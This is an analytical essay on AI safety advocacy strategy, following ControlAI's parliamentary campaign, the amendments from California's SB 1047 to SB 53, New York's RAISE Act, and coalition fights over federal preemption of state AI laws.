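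ControlAI runs a single-issue campaign aimed at legislators. Its staff ask for meetings, explain the risk of extinction and invite each politician to sign a statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. They came from more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The campaign has also spread abroad, and by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*.

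A success rate of nearly one in two is impressive, even if politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than average. Those who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". But a supporter of licensing or compulsory testing could sign that without wanting a ban.

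In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of them had also signed the milder statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories would have gone on to support a ban. The two lists may overlap much less than that, and the second appeared after a summer of AI hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Even so, this suggests that politicians who sign something mild can sometimes be persuaded to go further. The campaign still has far to go, since only about one in twenty members of the two houses joined the request.

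### Whether softening a belief is dishonest

Some advocates of a halt think it is wrong, as well as ineffective, to ask for less than one believes necessary. Connor Leahy, who now works with ControlAI, and Gabe made this case in 2023 in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who privately wanted work on artificial general intelligence to stop but, thinking this infeasible, campaigned for something milder while avoiding outright falsehoods. Leahy and Gabe count this as lying, because hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people has the same effect as stating a falsehood.

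Leahy and Gabe's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The two complained that AI safety advocates praised these policies much more loudly than they called for a halt. When Leahy and Gabe asked politicians for a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed. People who moderate a demand to look credible therefore make those who state it openly look less credible. A halt may seem extreme partly because people who want one keep quiet about it.

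If a hundred people are each afraid to speak first, a joint statement that publishes all their names at once removes much of the risk. Tegmark tried to go further in 2025, after somebody at a leading AI company told him that only fear for their career had kept them from signing. He invited employees to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did, with each employee choosing the number. That offer can reveal hidden support without asking anyone to take the risk alone, but it can't create new support.

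The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe was that they had used the word "lie" too broadly. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to succeed, without deceiving anyone unless they deny wanting $20. Another reader, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought that other social movements would have made no progress without compromise. A third asked whether most people at the funders and AI companies really wanted a halt. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating honest disagreement as concealment.

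The minimum-wage reply seems right about what to campaign for, but it doesn't cover how to answer a direct question. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. After another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". One of Leahy and Gabe's readers called this a lie of omission. A senator deciding how strict a law should be would have wanted to know whether "significant harm" included extinction.

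ControlAI's campaign would pass a reasonable test of honesty. It asks cautious legislators to sign in support of binding regulation, but anyone who reads its website or Miotti's articles can see that it wants a ban. Such selective emphasis is ordinary advocacy. It becomes deceptive when a group tells lawmakers that a mild law would be enough while believing otherwise, or hides its full position from them.

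The remaining objection to stating a full demand is that a demand nobody adopts changes nothing. One reader who replied to Tegmark found calls for a multinational ban hollow while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan. The reader wanted proposals modelled on real arms agreements, such as New START or the nuclear deal with Iran. MIRI's draft agreement partly addresses that complaint because it specifies who would have to limit what and how others would check, but it doesn't explain why the American and Chinese governments would agree.

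Whether the practical objection succeeds depends largely on how much a milder law is worth. Suppose a ban is worth 100 and a campaign could raise its chance of passing by half a percentage point, for an expected gain of 0.5. If a testing law is worth 10 and the same effort could raise its chance by ten percentage points, the expected gain is 1, and the testing law is the better cause. But Miotti thinks that merely slowing AI development would do nothing to prevent extinction. Someone who therefore values the testing law at 2 would expect a gain of only 0.2 from campaigning for it, and would favor the ban despite its poor prospects.

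Campaigning for an unpopular demand can also be useful later, if events make it more popular. Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November 2026 as the date of the bill's second reading and described it as unlikely to get much further without government support. But ControlAI had spent more than a year briefing legislators before the alarming events of summer 2026, and had prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers. When the public began to worry about superintelligence, MPs who wanted to respond had a bill ready to introduce.

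## How bills change when supporters are added

A bill's backers can keep all their demands while it has little chance of becoming law, but once it might pass, they have to decide which clauses to give up and whose support to seek in return. A series of bills on frontier AI that began in California in February 2024 left an unusually full record of such decisions.

### The bargaining over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The bill's plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, gave Economic Security California Action its own reason to take part, because the group wanted to loosen a few companies' hold on computing power.

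The first version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a detailed testing plan. Such a developer could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards. Fines could reach 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30 percent for later violations.

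The California Chamber of Commerce and the tech trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta also wrote to lawmakers, warning that the bill would endanger open-source models and rely on standards that did not exist.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. The Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could not know whether a model was dangerous until they had trained it, so nobody could honestly claim the exemption for safe models. The Assembly's privacy committee responded by removing the exemption, so every developer covered by the bill would have to assess its models. The committee also required outside audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

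The larger concessions came in August 2024, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that one of the company's main objections was that the Frontier Model Division would issue prescriptive guidance the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the Division from the bill and gave its main tasks to an existing agency, removed the penalty of perjury, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and a developer meets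 it by acting as a reasonable person would.

As a sponsor, Calvin had an interest in presenting these changes as clarifications. Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) described them as weakening the bill. But the same amendments also added a duty to publish. Developers would originally have sent their safety plans and audit reports privately to the Division. The amended bill had no Division to receive them, so it required developers to publish them, with redactions. Publication later became the core of SB 53.

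The concessions won Anthropic's cautious support, although the company still objected to some of the remaining audit powers. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, but passed the final one by only 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opponents had three more months to campaign before the final vote, so the amendments may not have caused the drop. Either way, the bill had enough votes in the legislature but still needed the governor's signature.

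### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it did not account for whether a model was used in risky settings and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The August amendments had barely addressed his objections.

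After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to study frontier AI. In April 2025, while the group was still working, Wiener had limited his next bill, SB 53, to CalCompute and whistleblower protection (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53*, 2025). In its final report in June, the group recommended more transparency and the reporting of dangerous incidents. Wiener added both to SB 53 in July.

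He then narrowed the bill again in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. Among other things, the amendments

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which a developer faces the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million
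- took away the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Encode's Adam Billen told legislators that this last round came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

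Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to what he would sign, and a coalition that took it literally might have spent a year redesigning the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 kept that threshold and added a revenue test, which focused it even more on the biggest companies. Three trade groups pointed this out in their letter opposing the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. SB 53 did answer Newsom's request for expert evidence, but the biggest change was in what companies had to do.

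### Who changed sides

Newsom was the more important of the two converts. The other, Anthropic, moved from cautious support for the amended SB 1047 to a full endorsement of SB 53, which it announced on 8 September, three days after the last amendments (Anthropic, 2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon out of date. He also liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies.

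The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements to SB 53 but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Chamber of Progress, another trade association, also remained opposed. Meta was no longer among the registered opponents. When a legislator asked why the large companies had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them.

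Other allies seem to have weakened the bill much less. Its registered supporters included California's main union federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, the Parents Television and Media Council, Oakland Privacy and many AI safety groups. Nothing in the legislative analyses suggests any of them asked for weaker duties in return. This fits the idea that varied supporters make a bill look broadly acceptable, but the bill also had to satisfy a governor who had already vetoed one version.

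The CalCompute clause shows how a provision can attract allies without taking anything away from the rest of a bill. It stayed in from the first version of SB 1047 to the final SB 53. The University of California, CalCompute's preferred host, registered its support, and unions received three of the 14 seats on the consortium that would plan it. The AI companies had little reason to object because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) gives an official estimate of $2.5 million for the planning alone. The clause also committed the state to fairly little, because the consortium could start work only if the legislature provided the money.

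### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before California's working group published its final report. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

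Unlike Newsom, who could only sign or veto a policy bill, New York Governor Kathy Hochul could sign one on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She argued that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

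Legislators accepted the California text as a base and then negotiated some stronger provisions back into it. The final version keeps the 72-hour deadline but reduces the fines to $1 million and $3 million and no longer requires companies to publish safety plans before they release a model, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

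| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Annual revenue above $500 million for large developers of frontier models |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, test models, undergo audits and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new model | Publish safety plans that explain how the company will handle various risks |
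| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for harm | The state could sue over violations that caused harm | No new liability | Fines for breaking the law's own rules |

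For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times SB 53's limit of $1 million. That limit is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with SB 53's heavier duties. But after its August amendments, SB 1047 allowed fines on developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, while SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer simply for failing to publish a required document. The trade groups called this an excessive penalty for what might be a paperwork error.

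### Two child-safety bills at once

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill about children and chatbots, and signed a milder one, SB 243. AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly committee that handled Wiener's bills, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. SB 243 requires operators to have procedures against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, to refer users to crisis services, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

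According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #138 Part 2*, child-safety advocates disagreed about whether SB 243 was too weak to support. The industry was also divided. Some companies and lobbyists considered the bill an acceptable alternative to AB 1064, while others wanted to fight both.

Advocates who backed SB 243 could secure some protection immediately. But a milder bill can make it easier for a governor to veto a stronger one, because he can still say that he has acted. The sponsors of Wiener's SB 1047 did not face this problem in 2024, when the governor had no obvious substitute on his desk. Advocates with two pending bills can reduce this risk by making their support for the milder one conditional on the stronger one, though this works only if they are willing to lose both.

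It is not clear that SB 243 caused AB 1064 to fail. Newsom said he feared that AB 1064 would unintentionally stop minors from using AI tools at all. Industry groups had made the same argument, and one ran more than two dozen online advertisements against the bill. Thezvi, who generally favours regulating the most powerful AI, read the final text and thought the lobbyists were right. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot seemed to cover ChatGPT and perhaps educational software. The bill also required companies to show that a chatbot was not foreseeably capable of putting validation ahead of accuracy, which may be impossible. Supporters would have given up little by narrowing the definition, and opponents would have lost their best argument.

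### Whether the concessions were worth making

One reading of the path from SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE is that the ambitious bill failed but made the later laws possible. The other is that the sponsors kept the name of AI safety regulation but gave up the parts that would have changed what companies do.

On the day of the veto, the sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) put forward an early form of the first reading, crediting the bill in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) with bringing AI safety to the front of a national movement. Sponsors would be likely to describe any defeat this way, so the sequence of events is better evidence. The veto led to the working group, which produced the report, and Wiener expanded SB 53 only after the report appeared. MultiState's *California's New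 AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given him the "green light". SB 53 also inherited its computing threshold, whistleblower protections and CalCompute from the failed bill.

Nobody knows, however, what Newsom would have done with a bill like SB 53 in 2024. If he would have signed it, SB 1047 delayed its supporters by a year. New York legislators started with strong demands and had a law within about six months, so a state doesn't need a failed bill first. SB 53 probably both hurt and helped them. It gave Hochul a weaker text to substitute for theirs, but it was also a text she was willing to sign, and they could then improve on it.

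Supporters of SB 53 provide some of the best evidence for the second reading. The Secure AI Project, which had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, called the requirements in the version before the September cuts "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. Advocates trying to pass a bill have an incentive to make it sound easy, but the text supports their descriptions. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risks but does not prescribe how to handle them. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

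In response to the charge that SB 53 achieves little, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. SB 53 makes it harder to do that quietly, and it lets the state fine a company that breaks its own published rules. This improves on a voluntary promise, although a company can still openly weaken a rule it finds inconvenient.

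The two readings differ most clearly when applied to individual clauses. The veto and the report help explain why SB 53 relies on transparency, so the first reading works well for publication and incident reporting. But according to the committee's analysis, independent audits also matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and the September amendments removed them anyway. Expert advice therefore can't explain their removal, which looks like a concession made partly to get the bill signed. The same is probably true of the cuts to fines, first in Sacramento and then in Albany.

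How much these changes matter to a group depends on why it joined the coalition. A group that mainly wanted the public to know what companies were testing for got much of what it wanted from SB 53. A group that expected companies to knowingly release dangerous models got very little, because the bill forbids lying about the danger but not releasing the model. That group could still reasonably have supported the bill if a ban on dangerous releases had no realistic chance in 2025.

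Unless federal law preempts SB 53, better evidence about its effects should arrive soon. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and from January 2027 California's emergency services office must report every year on the incidents that companies disclose. Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Since Anthropic already published a safety policy, its plan is weak evidence of whether the law changes behaviour. Disclosures of incidents that companies would otherwise have kept private would be much stronger evidence.

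## Blocking a law together and bargaining over one

SB 53 and the RAISE Act will survive only if Congress doesn't override them. Republican leaders in Washington tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws by statute, and both times an alliance of unions, parents' groups, artists, state officials and AI safety groups helped stop them. The alliance faced a harder choice in June 2026, when a Republican and a Democrat proposed freezing some state laws in exchange for real federal powers over frontier AI.

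The members of a blocking coalition need to agree only that a bill is worse than current law. In a compromise, some of them have to give up what they were defending in exchange for something only other members want. A union that opposes preemption because it would override state rules on hiring software gains nothing if a bill is amended to add audits for catastrophic risk, but the audits might make the bill better than current law for an AI safety group. The two allies would then disagree about the bill, even though the amendment made it worse for neither of them.

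### How the moratorium fell

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the ban, according to *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) by Demand Progress, the progressive campaign group that convened them. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the theatre union Actors' Equity, the school superintendents' association and the climate group 350.org. In the letter, Demand Progress (2025) and the other signatories acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the bill, but said they were "united" against the ban.

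Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren opposed the moratorium from the left and Steve Bannon from the right, but Republican senators' opposition mattered most. Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin banded together against it, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. By late June, the Senate version no longer banned state AI laws outright, but made some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing them. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to reject this version too.

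On 29 June Blackburn agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium. The moratorium would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted state laws that protect children online or stop people from copying someone's voice or likeness. Tennessee, which has a large music industry, has a law against such copying. But the exemptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents argued that companies could use this condition against the laws the two senators had promised to spare. Bannon and child-safety advocates attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day.

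She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

That margin exaggerates how much senators liked state AI laws. In a late 2025 essay, Anton Leicht writes that the Tech Right has money and expertise but few voters, so it does best on issues that the public ignores. He suggests that it stayed out of the fight once the moratorium became prominent and looked likely to lose, which left senators little reason to vote for it.

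Cruz won Blackburn over to the failed compromise for a day by offering exemptions for two causes she cared about. She might have kept supporting it if child-safety advocates had trusted the wording.

### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025 House Republicans considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Opposition had grown by then. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a letter from more than 250 organisations, and state lawmakers from both parties sent their own. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, acknowledged that the idea was controversial. The text that negotiators released on 7 December left preemption out.

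The Republicans who helped defeat preemption could have accepted it as part of the right federal law. Hawley told Fox News that he agreed Congress should create one national standard, and that it could start by banning chatbots for minors. Blackburn also wanted a federal framework, built around protecting children and consumers. Their preferred law was probably not the one that an AI safety group or a civil rights lawyer would have chosen.

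Some opponents turned down a trade in advance. On 2 December a group of whistleblower organisations wrote that they strongly supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, but would oppose any deal that exchanged it for preemption. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its co-signatories argued that employees would have few violations to report if Congress had preempted the laws that companies might violate. The argument is only partly right, because the bill would also protect employees who report serious dangers that break no law. But in some trades, the concession does reduce the value of what a group receives in return.

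Blocking works best when the other side needs votes. Trump's executive order against state AI laws did not need a vote in Congress, and he signed it on 11 December despite objections from Bannon, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis and California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of the draft covered research, education and jobs, but its rules for frontier AI went further than any state law.

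Those rules covered developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to the companies' records, staff and systems would have checked their work. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a month-long violation could have cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53.

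Supporters of SB 53 lost its audit requirement during the final bargaining in California. Illinois has since required audits, but they examine only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out that under the draft, auditors would also have judged whether the plan was good enough.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that works with companies to test their models, would have licensed the auditors. It would also have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this the draft's main advantage over state law. Companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient unless somebody can revoke their licences. Rules on the quality of safety plans would also help, because a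 company can now comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan with hardly any content, and Bullock gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

The draft also had gaps. A company could apparently hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's recommendations, although a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would make them binding. The draft's whistleblower clause protected only people who reported violations of federal law. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

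In exchange, the states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, also for three years. They could still have regulated how people used the models. The sponsors presented this as a narrow restriction, but training a model differently is often the best way to change how it behaves once people use it.

Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a rule about what chatbots may tell children could count as a rule about development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material,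 and might have overridden chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

Bullock, whose research is mostly about catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but harmful on balance as written. In Bullock's view, the main loss would have been the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the technology will be more powerful and its risks harder to deny.

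### The campaign against Trahan

Trahan's critics acted before they had the text. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading AI safety advocacy group, started a petition with Encode, Demand Progress, Public Citizen, Design It For Us and local activists. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* describes the petition as urging her not to co-sponsor legislation that banned state AI laws. More than forty groups wrote to her later that month.

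ARI announced two television-style advertisements on 1 June, three days before the draft appeared. One follows footage of 1960s civil rights marches with the charge that "AI oligarchs" want to roll back those rights and that Trahan is taking their side. The other sets alarming headlines to "Amazing Grace". MASSterList, a Massachusetts political newsletter, mocked the campaign and put its cost at six figures. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the campaign was meant to mobilise a broad coalition of Trahan's constituents (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).

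Two letters to Congress followed. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Two days later more than 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the whole draft. The signatories of Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) included the service workers' union SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers, Common Sense Media, the Songwriters Guild, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Center for Biological Diversity. The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, also signed.

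### Leicht's criticism

In July, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that AI safety groups could not seriously consider the offer because they had committed themselves to an alliance with child-safety groups, unions and populists to defeat the 2025 moratorium. Most of these allies would never give up state laws for rules that dealt only with frontier safety. The alliance was very good at mobilising against something, but its members agreed on little about what to do instead, and it was hard to turn to another purpose. Leicht feared that AI safety's champions would end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

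Leicht complained that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions. An AI safety group was using material about discrimination and violence to attack a member of Congress who had proposed compulsory audits of frontier developers. Other politicians who care about catastrophic risk but disagree with the alliance on privacy or copyright might conclude that they will face hostile advertisements if they propose something new. Leicht didn't think the bill would have passed anyway, so the damage was mainly to future proposals.

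Leicht had already supported this kind of deal in late 2025, when the policy writer Dean Ball proposed exchanging preemption for frontier safety rules. Leicht warned then that each side was tempted to wait for the other to grow weaker. Leicht also admits to liking the June draft. *The Flood* proposes that donors fund a wider range of AI safety organisations, so that some can accept a deal that others must refuse. This would give lawmakers more potential partners, but opponents could also more easily find one group willing to endorse a weak bill.

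The May petition is the best evidence for Leicht's main charge. ARI and Encode publicly opposed preemption, alongside their allies, before they had seen what Trahan would get in exchange for it. Even if no one had made an explicit promise, they would have found it awkward to announce, after reading the draft in June, that the audits justified accepting preemption. The advertisements also came before the draft, although Leicht's account makes them look like a response to it.

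But the groups could have reached the same position without any loyalty to their allies. Bullock opposed the draft as written after examining it mainly in terms of catastrophic risk. AI safety groups had their own reasons to value state laws, since states had passed binding rules on frontier AI and Congress had not. Transformer reported that AI safety people were divided over the draft, and noted that even narrower preemption would have stopped states from tightening their frontier rules.

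Bullock predicted that most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if Congress overrode only the state laws it was replacing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to this. Its ban on new state duties for developers covered only risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, and it left states free to protect minors and enforce general laws. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, praised the sponsors for substantive improvements to the draft. In September, however, leading AI safety groups still insisted that states must be able to go beyond federal rules. Either Bullock had misjudged these groups or the alarming events of the summer had led them to demand more.

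### Why the groups refused

The June signatories described the draft's proposals on audits and enforcement as legitimate, but argued that Congress could pass them on their own merits and should not have to take away state powers in exchange. This is a reasonable statement of what they wanted, but it leaves open how to persuade Republicans whose main reason to support the audits was preemption.

Their argument about lawsuits was stronger. They expected that if preemption became law, AI companies would claim that almost any state rule regulated development. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case the state would eventually have won. Since the freeze was to last only three years, a company could get most of the benefit just by litigating for that long. The signatories pointed to AB 1064, the California children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. Its critics had said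 that companies would need to change how they trained and tested their models.

Carson gave ARI's own objection in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. He said the draft would turn the existing floor of state protections into a "federal ceiling". He argued that state legislators had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled, and that they needed to be able to respond as the technology changed.

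According to Leicht, the groups also believed that waiting would probably bring better terms, because they expected public concern and new state laws to strengthen their position. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's bipartisan deal. Transformer warned that people worried about advanced AI did not have time to wait for such a House. How much the delay matters depends on how likely a better law is and how soon the dangers arrive. But the immediate loss from refusing was probably small, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition to the draft and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

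### Different offers to different allies

Supporters of preemption made similar offers to the child-safety side of the alliance. The five-year moratorium that Cruz negotiated with Blackburn exempted children's online safety. When Trump signed his executive order, David Sacks stressed that the administration would not go after state laws that protected children online. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, some covering AI chatbots. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that two broader proposals, the Kids Online Safety Act and the children's privacy bill COPPA 2.0, divided the parties partly because of preemption.

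If national protections for children were paired with preemption, a parents' group would gain those protections but give up some power to seek stricter ones from the states. Supporters of preemption could draw parents' groups, the opponents Republican senators find hardest to oppose, out of the alliance. The remaining unions, civil rights lawyers and AI safety groups would be easier to portray as opponents of business. Some of the people making these offers surely wanted to protect children, but the offers could split the alliance whatever their motives.

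The June draft contained a similar offer to the AI safety side, with audits instead of child protection. To see why allies might refuse such offers together, suppose an AI safety group and a parents' group each value the current state laws at 4. Each receives an offer that it values at 6 but the other values at 1.

| | AI safety group | Parents' group |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse, and state laws remain | 4 | 4 |
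| Congress passes the audit deal | 6 | 1 |
| Congress passes the child-safety deal | 1 | 6 |
| Congress is equally likely to pass either deal | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If each group supports its own deal and Congress is equally likely to pass either, each can expect 3.5, which is less than the 4 they would get by refusing. An agreement not to make separate deals therefore helps both, even though it sometimes requires one to turn down an offer it likes. Leicht treats the AI safety groups' commitments as a disadvantage, but they may also have discouraged the groups' allies from trading away frontier safety.

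The allies could do better with a single bill that gave both groups what they wanted, and they would have no reason to refuse it if it also protected everyone else. Bullock argues that it makes little political sense to override state child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in a bill that does nothing for children. But each additional ally has another demand, and Obernolte also had to keep the support of Republicans who already considered the draft's preemption too narrow.

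### The letter of 16 September

By September the Senate had become the most likely place for a deal. Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. The negotiators disagreed about how far to go, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell had made her concerns public.

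On 16 September, the day after that Reuters report, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate what they called the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories set three conditions:

- The government, not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent audits of AI models must be compulsory.
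- Federal law must be a floor that leaves states free to add stricter rules.

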